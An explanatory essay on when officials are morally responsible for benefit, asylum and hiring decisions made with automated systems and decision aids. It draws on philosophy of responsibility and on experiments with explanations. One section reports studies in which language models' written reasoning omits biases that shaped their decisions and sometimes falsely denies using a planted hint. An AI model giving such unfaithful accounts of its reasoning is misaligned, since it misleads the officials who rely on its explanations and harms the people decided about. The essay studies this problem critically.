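# What officials must know to be responsible for decisions made with automated systems

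## Automated decisions in government and the idea of responsibility

Governments use software in many decisions about individuals, such as whether a household was overpaid benefits or whether a person should get asylum. Some of these decisions are fully automated. In others, an official confirms, signs or authorises the result, and the agency treats the decision as that official's own. When such a decision is wrong and harms someone, whether the official is to blame depends partly on what the official knew. Under what philosophers call the epistemic condition of responsibility, a person deserves blame or praise for an act only if they knew, or could and should have known, certain things about it.

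Most philosophical work on the epistemic condition deals with ordinary acts, not software. At least one writer, Schepers (2023), has asked whether an individual civil servant can use automated decision-making systems without undermining that condition, in a master's thesis at the University of Twente titled *Automated decision-making systems and the epistemic condition of moral responsibility*.

### What the systems do

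The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote in advance. A program might compare the income a claimant declared with the income another public body has on record, and recalculate the benefit if the two differ. The French family-benefits offices, the Caisses d'allocations familiales (Caf), carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 92% of them were automatic corrections based on data exchanged with bodies such as the public employment service, according to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*.

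To build a trained model, analysts take past cases with known outcomes, and a statistical procedure calculates how much weight each fact about a case should carry. Nobody writes down what makes a file suspect. Caf put a new model of this kind into use in January 2026. Its analysts started from 12,000 files that staff had picked at random and checked, and looked for what distinguished the files with a large and lasting overpayment (at least €600, over at least six months). The model uses logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a household by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. Other things being equal, receiving the French minimum-income benefit raises a household's score, and so does having a child over nineteen. People still decided what the model should predict, and they kept nationality, sex and address out of it. Staff use the scores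 to help choose which files to check.

Language models produce text instead of a score. In Britain the Home Office uses one to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to fifty pages or more. In the written answer *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament in April 2026 that the tool had become operational but was only an aid, and that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. A summary can influence a decision in ways that are hard to spot afterwards, because it doesn't show which facts it omits. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives some idea of how often this might happen. Specialists read every summary before the pilot's caseworkers saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Far fewer summaries appear to be checked in live use. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*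 (2026), by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, puts the share that Home Office experts checked between April and July at 0.3%.

According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, immigration judges in Britain may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, a language model assistant, to fill in decision templates, but their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis and they remain solely responsible for the judgment.

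### Who decides

Caf's automatic corrections are automated decisions, meaning they take effect without an official considering the individual case. Caf's risk score and the Home Office's summary are decision aids, meaning software that gives an official a score, flag, recommendation or draft but leaves the final decision to the official.

A single service can include both decisions made by officials and decisions made automatically. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained model to look for fraud among people who ask for an advance on their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An employee reviews each request the model rates as high-risk and decides whether to pay. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, states that the model makes no automated decisions. But it also compares the waiting time for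 these requests with that for requests that go through automatically. Some advances are therefore approved without an official's decision, although an official makes every refusal that starts with the model.

According to the same record, the department guards against bias by mixing the high-risk cases with cases from a control group, and by not telling the employee that a model made the referral or how risky the model rated the case. As a result, an official can handle a case referred by a model without knowing that a model was involved.

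Systems like these involve two kinds of official. The caseworker decides single cases with a decision aid. The authorising official, a manager, senior civil servant or minister, approves the system's use. For the advances model, DWP names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the "senior responsible owner". The two kinds of official are likely to know different things. Someone in the owner's position can see overall results, such as that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection, but need never open a claimant's file. The caseworker has the file open but may not know how often the model is wrong.

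### One case to think with

A benefits agency might use a system that searches claims and flags some as overpaid. A caseworker sees each flag alongside the claimant's file. If the caseworker confirms the flag, the agency sends the claimant a debt notice. The caseworker can also reject the system's recommendation, which is called an override. The senior manager who approved this procedure never sees individual cases.

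The system sometimes flags a claim that has nothing wrong with it. If the caseworker confirms the flag, a person who owes nothing receives a demand for money. In the imagined agency, the caseworker's review is almost the only safeguard between a flag and a debt. The French arrangement is less harsh because a high score leads to a check, and a debt follows only if the check finds an overpayment.

### What "responsible" means

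Suppose an automated system wrongly flags a claimant, and she receives a demand for money she does not owe. People can be responsible for this in several senses, and an official may be responsible in one sense but not in another.

The question of who is responsible can be a question about causes. The caseworker's click caused the notice to go out, and so did the manager's earlier approval. But causing a harm is not the same as being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that this person deserves blame for the explosion, even though they caused it.

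The epistemic condition applies to responsibility in the sense of blameworthiness, which means being a fitting target of blame for something one has done. Some philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, have instead justified blame by its good effects on later conduct. An agency might find that view attractive, since disciplining one caseworker could make the others more careful. But the same reasoning could support blaming someone whom everybody knows to be innocent, as long as it made the others more careful. Nearly everyone who writes about the epistemic condition takes the backward-looking view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*.

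A person is answerable for a decision if others can properly ask them for their reasons, whether or not they are to blame. Suppose the caseworker read the claimant's file carefully, but an employer had reported wages for the wrong person. The claimant is still entitled to ask why she got the notice. "Your employer's records showed a second job" is a real answer, and a caseworker who can give it may not be to blame. "The system flagged you" is a much weaker answer because it gives the claimant nothing to check or dispute.

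Legal liability concerns what a court can order and against whom. A court may order an agency to repay money without finding that any individual in it deserves blame.

Finally, responsibility can mean a duty yet to be carried out, such as a duty to take care. DWP uses the word this way in the phrase "senior responsible owner", which describes someone whose job is to look after a system and implies nothing about fault. An official who neglects a duty to check may be to blame for what happens next, but a false flag can also get through when an official has checked properly.

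### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is blameworthy for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. If an agency's software sent a debt notice whatever the caseworker pressed, she would have no control over the notice and could not be blamed for sending it, however much she knew. Some philosophers treat the knowledge condition as part of the control condition, arguing that people cannot deliberately avoid a wrong they are unaware of. Even so, whether an official had enough control and whether she knew enough are different questions, and she can meet one condition while failing the other.

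Fernando Rudy-Hiller's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses an example to separate the parts of the knowledge condition. John freely presses a button on a wall, without a good reason. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be to blame, he may need to have been aware of his act, its effects, its moral significance and its alternatives.

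It seems wrong to blame John for starting the treadmill with Mary on it if he thought the button was a light switch, or if he knew what the button did but not that Mary was there. In both cases, "pressing a button" and "starting the treadmill with Mary on it" are true descriptions of what he did, but he knew only the first. The caseworker's click also has several true descriptions. She is confirming a flag and clearing an item from a queue, and she may also be telling someone to pay a debt that does not exist.

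John's act broke Mary's arm. Philosophers disagree about how specific his beliefs about the effect must have been for him to be responsible for it. Some think he must have believed that this kind of injury might happen, while others think it enough if he believed that somebody might get hurt. Writers often require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the effect, which is an easier condition to meet than actual foresight. A caseworker will nearly always know that a notice goes out, but she may never have thought about what a claimant with no savings does on receiving one.

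John might also know that Mary will fall and see nothing wrong with that. Whether this excuses him is one of the main disputes in the field. One side holds that he is responsible only if he believes that what he is doing is wrong. The other holds that he need only be aware of what makes it wrong, in this case that it will hurt Mary, whatever he thinks of that. Similarly, a caseworker might know that some notices reach people who owe nothing and think this is acceptable if it helps catch the people who do owe. If awareness of the harm is enough for responsibility, her sincere belief that the harm is acceptable does not excuse her.

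The philosopher Neil Levy holds that people are to blame only if they believed they could have done something else and understood what it was. John could have left the button alone, and presumably he knew it. A caseworker who thinks the agency forbids overrides may not meet this condition. Carolina Sartorio rejects the requirement, arguing that a person can be blameworthy even while believing that no alternative exists, provided that the belief did not interfere with their deliberation. Her view would cover a caseworker who wrongly thinks overrides are forbidden but would have confirmed the flag anyway.

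"Knowledge" is a slightly misleading word for what these requirements have in common. In Gideon Rosen's example, a man poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he does not strictly know that the powder is arsenic, but he correctly believes it is, and he is as much to blame as if he had known. Many philosophers therefore require only true belief, though some also require the belief to be reasonable and others do not even require it to be true. By the true-belief standard, a caseworker who confirms a flag she is sure is false cannot plead that she did not know, even if she was relying on a hunch. Philosophers also disagree about whether the person must be consciously thinking of the belief when they act.

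### Blame for the act and blame for an earlier fault

Ignorance does not always excuse a person. Perhaps John believed that the button was a light switch only because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or had walked past a sign explaining what the button did. Most philosophers think that he may still be to blame, because his ignorance is culpable, meaning that he is to blame for it.

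In that case, his blame has a different basis. A person is directly responsible for an act if they met all the conditions for responsibility, including the epistemic one, when they acted. A person is derivatively responsible if they did not meet every condition when they acted, but did meet them at some suitable earlier time when they committed a fault, such as failing to inquire. Philosophers call this "tracing" the responsibility back to the earlier time.

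A caseworker who sees from the file that the claimant owes nothing, and confirms the flag anyway, may deserve direct blame. If she did not see it because she had skipped the training on how to read the file, any blame would be derivative. Any blame for the manager is also likely to be derivative, since the manager knows nothing about this claimant and the only fault may have been approving the system months earlier without asking how often it flags people who owe nothing. Perhaps neither of them was ever at fault, which would leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems that someone should be to blame although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

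## Knowing what one is doing, and whether that takes an explanation

A caseworker who confirms a flag, like John when he pressed the button, may know what she is doing under one description and not under another. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made this idea central to the philosophy of action in the 1950s and 1960s. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, warns a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions, and the man knows what he is doing under the first three.

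Suppose a benefits system flags people born abroad more often than other people with the same finances. A caseworker who confirms one of these flags may not know that she is also discriminating against the claimant. It could then be fair to blame her for working too fast, for example, but not for discriminating.

### From responsibility to explanations

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022) build on this idea to argue that people who decide with a decision aid often need an explanation of its advice. Their example comes from private hiring. Herbert, a human resources manager, fills a management post with the help of a system that recommends applicants. The argument has five steps:

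1. When a decision can seriously wrong somebody, there should be a person whom others can rightly blame if it does.
2. Often only the person who makes the final decision can play that part. The system's developers and buyers may have had no way to foresee the particular wrong, or may have chosen the best system there was.
3. The person who decides is directly responsible only if she is in a position to know her act under the descriptions that matter morally.
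4. If the system is opaque, so that she sees its inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other, she is often not in that position.
5. An explanation of the advice can put her in it.

They give two reasons for step 1. The prospect of blame makes decision-makers more careful. And an applicant whom a company turns down because of her race seems entitled to have somebody own up and make amends, in a way that the victim of a natural disaster is not. They allow exceptions to step 2, such as decisions that must be made faster than any person could make them.

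The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5, which Baum and colleagues defend with two versions of Herbert's story. In one, the system recommends excluding April because she is a Black woman. The system is accredited, so Herbert has good grounds to think it unbiased, and his ignorance is not his fault. When he follows the recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. Baum and colleagues count it as discrimination even though Herbert is not prejudiced. An explanation that listed race and sex among the grounds would put him in a position to know that he was discriminating. They think an explanation would often help even if the system had relied on stand-ins for race, such as April's college, hobbies and postcode. Herbert would find these either suspicious or irrelevant,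 and he could check how the system had rated similar candidates.

In the other version, Herbert has read the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system leaves her out. Herbert has good reasons for his choice, including her work experience and her grades from Yale, but he could still be wrong. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues call his decision arbitrary whichever way he decides. Even if he secretly wanted to damage the company, he wouldn't know which choice would do it. On their view, a person who cannot make a decision serve his own goals is not directly responsible for it.

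They conclude that pairing a human decision-maker with an opaque system creates a dilemma. The system's advice is pointless when the person agrees with it or already has conclusive reasons for a decision. When the person and the system disagree and the person's reasons are inconclusive, the advice could improve the decision, but it also undermines the responsibility that the person was there to bear.

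The story applies fairly well to a benefits agency. Suppose a caseworker has checked the payslips and thinks the claimant declared her income correctly, but the system flags an overpayment. The claimant's working hours may fit a pattern that, in past cases, went with an undeclared second job, or the software may have counted one employer twice. If the caseworker sees only the flag, she doesn't know which. One difference is that Herbert's choice among several good candidates is partly a matter of judgement, while the claimant either owes the money or doesn't, and somebody can usually find out.

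Baum and colleagues want explanations in the form of reasons, because people normally settle disagreements by comparing reasons. They count any information that weighed for or against a software recommendation as a reason, without implying that the software is aware of anything. The explanation would give the most important reasons, how much each counted, and where one fact cancelled another. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also as a mark against April. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he can't tell which of the bribe's two effects he disagrees with.

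The explanation "wages from a second employer" would be useful to the caseworker, because she can check whether the wages belong to this claimant. "Regular income of £900 a month" would also be useful if she knows that the £900 was a single payment of arrears.

### Deciding without knowing who is right

The fact that a caseworker cannot tell which choice is right doesn't seem enough to show that she is not responsible for the choice she makes. Even if she can't tell whether the claimant owes money, she knows that confirming the flag may send a demand to a person who owes nothing. If she decided by tossing a coin, the claimant would have good reason to be angry with her. People are often to blame for acts whose outcome they could not predict. For example, overtaking on a blind bend is wrong because the driver doesn't know whether a car is coming.

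Baum and colleagues could accept this and answer that she is to blame only under some descriptions of what she did. She is responsible for risking somebody else's money, but not for discriminating. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows their conclusion. In the disagreement case, opaque advice would remove blame for particular wrongs but leave plenty of blame for carelessness. Only the other case, where Herbert trusts an accredited system and suspects nothing, seems to leave nobody to blame.

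The benefits case also supports the argument less well than the hiring case does. Herbert has to pick somebody, and wrongly excluding April may look to him about as bad as wrongly including her. The caseworker can usually put the file aside and ask for another payslip. Her two possible mistakes are also very unequal, since a false debt can ruin a person without savings, while an agency that misses an overpayment can look again later. An agency could make it a rule to demand money only when the file itself shows the debt. A caseworker who followed this rule would know what to do whenever she and an opaque system disagreed, and her decision would not be arbitrary. Good evidence of how often the system is right might also settle such a disagreement without an explanation.

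Advice can also be useful when the system and the caseworker agree. If she suspects an overpayment and a system that works independently of her flags it too, she has better grounds than before. The dilemma also leaves out systems that only choose which files to open. Caf's risk score does this, and DWP even hides from its employees that a model made the referral. Such systems are useful even though they give the employee no recommendation to disagree with.

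### Advice from people

Officials have always relied on other people's judgement, such as that of the doctor who reports on whether a claimant can work. They can't observe the doctor's reasoning directly either. Baum and colleagues admit that the reasons people give for their own acts are often approximations of something far more complicated. People may also leave out what moved them. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which a CV with a white-sounding name was more likely to bring an interview than an otherwise identical CV with an African-American-sounding name. Presumably few of those employers would have given the name as their reason.

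If opaque advice removed an official's responsibility, much human advice should remove it too. A doctor's advice differs from software's in two ways. The official can question the doctor about the particular patient, and a pointed question may lead the doctor to notice a mistake. More importantly, a doctor who discriminates can herself be blamed, so the claimant has someone to be angry with even if the official is innocent. With software, the claimant has no such person. The argument therefore depends on the lack of anyone behind the advice who could take the blame, not on software being more opaque than people. An agency could try to fix that lack in ways other than adding explanations.

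### Whether explanations report what moved the system

An explanation gives the caseworker knowledge only if it is true, and how easily an agency can ensure this depends on the kind of system. With a logistic regression like Caf's, anyone who has the weights can list exactly what raised a household's score. But these factors may not be reasons for the decision the caseworker has to make. For example, having a child over nineteen raises the score because of a pattern in past cases, which is some reason to open the file but hardly any reason to think that this household owes money. Such an explanation might still help the caseworker by showing her how little the flag has to do with the claimant's own conduct.

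To explain more complex models, analysts often use methods such as LIME, which builds a simpler model that behaves like the original for cases close to the one in question, and then explains the simpler model. Baum and colleagues think such approximations can be good enough. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues warn in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that these approximations can be incomplete, imprecise or even misleading.

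Language models can explain decisions in fluent prose and give the kind of reasons that Baum and colleagues recommend. Many write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that leads up to the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) examined whether this reasoning mentions the facts that influence the decision. They had seven models from 2025 screen applications for jobs, loans or university admission, with between 1,336 and 2,500 files for each task. Another language model suggested facts that might matter, and the researchers produced two versions of each file that differed in one such fact. They called a bias hidden if the fact shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

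Hidden biases appeared in all three tasks. In hiring, most favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names, by about three to five percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but religion appeared in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. For one pair of files with identical finances, the reasoning described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

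The effects are small, and in most files the fact about religion changed nothing. But an official who read either of those two explanations would see a respectable financial reason and no mention of religion. Even with an explanation, she would be in the same position as Herbert with the accredited system. In one way she would be worse off, because the explanation would give her a false account of what she was doing.

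Other research also finds that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the question, and models frequently used the hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models even wrote that there was no hint. But according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, written reasoning tends to be accurate when a model needs it to get the answer right. A yes-or-no judgement on a benefits file may often be too simple to require it, and Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even reasoning a model needs can leave something out. Developers might be able to make written reasoning more accurate. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the parts of the input that a model's reasoning presents as decisive, and training the model so that its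 answers change accordingly.

### Experiments with and without explanations

Baum and colleagues make a claim about what an explanation enables a person to know. Most experiments instead measure outcomes such as trust in the advice or the quality of decisions, and few involve public officials.

One that does is *'Just like I thought'* (2023), by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each, for a total of 294, in which a mock system predicted a suspect's escape route and recommended one of two places to go. The advice either fitted what officers would normally expect or went against it. Some officers also got a short explanation, for example that people who rob cash machines often flee by the motorway. Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their own judgement, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations changed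 trust by about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not score the choices as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help officers notice bad advice, but it suggests that a sentence or two of reasons will seldom resolve a disagreement like Herbert's.

In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025), 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people worked with a system that predicted where crime would occur. The system explained its predictions with text, pictures, both or neither. Text and pictures together raised the officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions. No format helped people trust the system appropriately, meaning neither too much nor too little. The evidence about officers is weak because there were only 12 across the four formats, though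 the larger lay group did no better.

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports more encouraging results from an experiment in which participants decided 30 cases modelled on Dutch asylum and residence applications. They worked unaided, with a rule-based system whose rules they could inspect, or with a trained model that gave a recommendation and a level of certainty but no reasons. Both systems gave wrong advice half the time. On average, participants decided 23.2 cases correctly unaided, 24.7 with the trained model and 25.8 with the rule-based system.

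Most of these participants were master's students, although the researchers also tried the task on a few civil servants and saw no reason to think their results differed. It is odd that the recommendations helped at all, since a yes-or-no recommendation that is right half the time carries no information by itself. Perhaps having something to check made people read more closely, and the visible rules served as a checklist. If so, the rules might have worked as well without a recommendation.

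Goyal and colleagues come closest to testing what Baum and colleagues say about stand-ins. Lay participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. For some participants, the model used gender itself. For others, it used the applicant's university, so that women's colleges stood in for gender. The model's explanation showed how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. It helped people notice the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used the university instead. This gives reason to doubt that Herbert would recognise April's college and postcode as stand-ins, though a manager with long experience might do better than these participants.

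The explanations also made people more likely to go along with the biased model, whether or not they had noticed anything unfair. This is awkward for the argument from responsibility. Baum and colleagues want explanations partly because the prospect of blame should make people more careful, and here people seem to have become less careful. Someone who sees that gender lowered an applicant's score, and accepts the score anyway, knows what she is doing under the relevant description, so the explanation has closed the responsibility gap without helping the applicant.

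Telling participants directly that the model was biased, and which universities went with which gender, did help. They then noticed the unfairness and made fairer predictions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for parole. Its 48 non-expert participants each decided cases alone, with a system's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. The files paired identical criminal histories with different sexes and ethnicities, so any difference in treatment came from the participants or the advice. People decided more fairly with the chart than they did alone, but only marginally more fairly than with recommendations and no chart. The bias figures were randomly generated, so participants learned nothing true about the system. The chart may simply have reminded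 them to be careful.

Explanations can also affect how responsible people feel. In an online experiment, Matschak and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with AI advice, and gave only some of them explanations. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which made people less likely to drop a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also made people see the system as more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both changes made the same mistake more likely. Feeling less responsible doesn't make a person less to blame, but it is an awkward side effect of explanations, which are supposed to keep a human responsible.

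These findings may vary partly because tasks differ in how well people can do them without help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations reliably made people better at spotting deceptive texts, which they did badly unaided. An experienced caseworker with the payslips in front of her may gain less from an explanation.

### Finding unfairness without an explanation

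If it helps to tell officials about a bias directly, an agency could try to do so case by case. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a fairness monitor, a separate program that tests the scoring system while an official is using it. In their invented example, a university scores applicants for a doctoral programme by their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. An employee called Unica has to catch unfair scores, which she can hardly do by reading files one at a time. The monitor searches for other possible applicants whom the system would treat too differently from the one in front of her. It checks this condition:

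d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′))

Here i and i′ are the data of two applicants, and P(i) and P(i′) are their scores. The function d_in measures how different the applicants are, d_out measures how different their scores are, and f gives the largest acceptable difference in scores for a given difference between applicants. If two applicants are nearly alike but their scores are far apart, the monitor alerts Unica.

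In a benefits agency, a monitor might report that a claimant would not be flagged if she lived in a different postcode. The caseworker would then have grounds to suspect that she would be discriminating by confirming the flag, even if nobody could tell her how the system worked. Herbert lacked this knowledge. The caseworker would not have to work out what the postcode stood for.

The formula cannot determine which differences between claimants matter or how much, so someone must make that moral judgment. The monitor would also miss any mistake that the system makes with all claimants alike, such as counting every payment of arrears as regular income.

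### What the claimant is owed

Grant, Behrends and Basl give a different reason for preferring transparent systems. On their view, people who make important decisions about others owe them consideration. Roughly, a decision-maker has to inform herself properly about the person and give what she learns due weight when she acts. An opaque recommendation makes this difficult, because she can't tell which facts about the person it reflects or whether it gives them the right weight.

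A claimant could then object when a caseworker confirms a flag without understanding it, even if the flag is correct and the claimant owes the money. She could make a similar objection to a fully automated decision. The argument from responsibility supports neither objection, because it is about ensuring that somebody is to blame when a decision wrongs a person.

The two views also lead to different remedies. A fairness monitor that raises no alarm suggests that the system treats similar claimants alike, but it adds nothing to what the caseworker knows about this claimant's life. She might satisfy the duty of consideration by reading the whole file and telephoning the employer, even with no explanation of the flag, but she would not satisfy it by glancing at an explanation and clicking past it.

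How much thought officials should give a decision presumably depends on the stakes. Few people would insist that an official consider every one of Caf's automatic corrections, but more would expect it before a family on the minimum income is told to repay several thousand euros.

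## Relying on a system one cannot check

A caseworker can check some flags by reading the file and calling the employer. But she can't check everything, and officials rely on other people for much of what they act on. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence. One person depends on another when she has good reason to believe that the other has good reason to believe a claim, but can't assess the claim herself. Hardwig gave the example of his own belief in the theory of relativity, for which he had to rely on physicists.

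Relying on a source one cannot check is often rational. But when the source is wrong, the person who trusted it has acted on false information, and someone may have been harmed as a result.

### Van den Hoven's argument

In a 1998 chapter on public office and information technology, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people who depend on computers for information can cease to be responsible for what they do with it. Rooksby (2009) sets out this argument to criticise it in *How to be a responsible slave*. The argument concerns expert information systems, which store or generate information for decision-makers such as airport control tower staff.

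Van den Hoven describes a working situation that he calls an epistemic niche. It has four conditions:

- The user can't monitor everything the computers are doing, or can't keep track of it all.
- She has to decide, has very little time, and can't get expert help from outside.
- The system may contain errors, such as programming bugs, a mistaken model of the world, or faults that appear only when several systems work together.
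- For these reasons, she can't question the system in the ways people normally use to find out who is an expert and whether to trust them.

Van den Hoven calls a user epistemically enslaved if she works in such a niche and depends epistemically on the system in it. She has been trained to treat the system's picture of the world as accurate, and people can't choose their beliefs, so on his account she can't help believing its information. She lacks intellectual autonomy because she doesn't know the grounds for the claims she accepts. She therefore can't decide for herself what to do, or fully justify to others what she has done. Van den Hoven thinks a morally autonomous person must be able to do both, and he concludes that she is not responsible for a disaster that results from the system's error. In the abstract of a related paper, *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he worries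 that computer users' "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp".

The benefits caseworker meets only some of these conditions. She can't inspect the system, and it may contain errors. But she can phone the employer, and a suspected overpayment rarely needs an answer within the hour. If she has to clear forty flags a day, the time pressure comes from her managers, who could reduce it.

### Dependence, belief and discretion

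Rooksby objects that epistemic enslavement is too common to remove responsibility, since it amounts to little more than depending on an expert while in a hurry. By that standard, people are enslaved to their mechanics, the makers of their power tools and even their glasses. Van den Hoven worries especially about computers because, unlike a mechanic, a computer can't take the blame. Rooksby replies that ordinary equipment also fails without its designer or builder being at fault. This also counts against the argument in the last section that software advice is special because nobody is accountable for it.

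Rooksby also denies that the system forces anyone to believe it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim, which is feeling that it is true, from accepting it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in reasoning. Suppose a control-tower worker has seen a plane heading for a runway, but the system shows the runway as clear. She may keep believing that the runway isn't clear but accept that it is, because the system is generally much more reliable than she is. If there is an accident, she can say that it was rational to defer to the system, but not that she was compelled to.

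In one respect this makes her position worse than van den Hoven supposed. She believes there is a plane on the runway, so she isn't ignorant of the danger. Similarly, a caseworker who feels sure the claimant owes nothing, but confirms the flag because the system is usually right, has the true belief that many philosophers think blame requires. Her defence has to be that deferring was reasonable. That depends on how often the system is right when a careful person disagrees with it, and it may be right much less often in those cases than it is overall.

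Rooksby's last objection is that officials often have a choice about what to do with information, even if they can't help believing it. Van den Hoven discusses a case in which French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car after a computer wrongly identified the car as stolen. The computer did not recommend any course of action. Rooksby assumes that the officers had less deadly options, and argues that they could have avoided killing the driver even though they did not know the computer was wrong, so they are answerable for what they did, whether or not they are answerable for believing that the car was stolen. Rooksby leaves open whether they are also to blame.

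Even if the computer had been right about the car, the officers would still have needed a justification for shooting the driver, and the theft of a car is hardly one. Their false belief therefore excuses very little. But if the benefits caseworker's flag were correct, it would usually be proper to send the debt notice. Her ignorance could therefore be a complete excuse, provided that she couldn't reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The discretion that matters in her case is whether to call before she confirms.

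### The duty to make the task possible

To keep some responsibility with users, Van den Hoven proposes that anybody who has a task also has a meta-task responsibility, a duty to ensure that conditions allow her to do the task without causing harm. A caseworker who had no way to check the flag would then have at best a partial excuse, because she should have made sure beforehand that she could check it. This is a kind of derivative responsibility, since the fault lies in having accepted bad working conditions earlier.

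Rooksby accepts part of this. A man who plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy meat for his dog should make sure that he has Saturdays free and knows which bus to catch, and perhaps also that the butcher will have the meat. In an organisation, however, the equivalent of checking on the butcher would be for every employee to check that all her colleagues and superiors were doing their jobs and that all the computers were working properly. Rooksby argues that this duty belongs to the group as a whole until the group assigns it to somebody, such as a manager or an outside assessor.

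There are also practical reasons not to put the whole duty on each employee. Most employees can't find faults in software. Even an expert inspection is likely to miss many of them, and the employee couldn't judge whether the expert had done the job well. Information systems mix what people typed in with what the computer generated, so an employee who sees a wrong entry may not know where it came from. A junior official could be responsible for detecting falsehoods that her superiors had entered.

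Rooksby would rather organisations divide the checking according to what works best and what is fair. Organisations should train employees and give them extra time for any supervision. Employees can use the quieter parts of their work to consider whether the system is behaving oddly, and report it if so. They need somewhere to report it, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints office. Rooksby admits that when a group shares the duty, there may be no obvious person to answer for a disaster.

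This seems a fairer division than van den Hoven's, but it leaves the individual caseworker with a small duty. She needn't repeat the agency's checks, but she does need some reason to think it has made them. She can ask who tested the system and when, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of software. If nobody can tell her, she has less reason to trust the flags than she thought. The authorising official has a much larger duty, because one of the main purposes of approval is to establish whether the system works.

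### Whether a good track record is enough

If the agency has tested the system and found that it is usually right, the caseworker may not need to know how it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a similar view, called computational reliabilism, in 2018. They argued that researchers can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that is too complex for anybody to follow step by step, if the simulation is reliable. Their view builds on an older theory in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

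They describe four sources of evidence for reliability, of which a track record is only one. Researchers can check that the program computes what it is meant to compute and that its results match the world. They can also test whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, look at past successes and failures, and draw on experts' knowledge of how to build and use such models.

In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI. They argued that a system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result, but not in acting on it without also considering what would be good for the patient. Similarly, a reliable flag might justify a caseworker in believing that there was an overpayment, but the caseworker would still have to decide whether to demand the money at once from a family that has none.

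Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing opaque systems with human experts. People reasonably leave their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane, although few could follow the forecasters' reasoning. Ross thinks people demand transparency mainly because they want to know whether a system is trustworthy. If they can find this out in another way, it may be ethical to use the system without understanding it. The caseworker might then not need the explanations that Baum and colleagues recommend.

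Babushkina describes a case that shows how a track record can mislead. A system distinguishes wolves from dogs that look like wolves, and its makers report a high success rate. But every wolf in the pictures used to build it stood in snow, and the system classifies pictures by their background. So it may fail on pictures with other backgrounds, and a person who uses it to decide whether to take an animal home as a pet has no way of knowing this. A benefits system could have the same weakness. If its builders tested it mainly on people with one steady job, its success rate is weak evidence that it will be right about a claimant with three irregular ones.

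Reliabilists can accept this and say that the system was never reliable for such cases. But then the official needs to know which cases the record covers, and she can't learn that from a single percentage.

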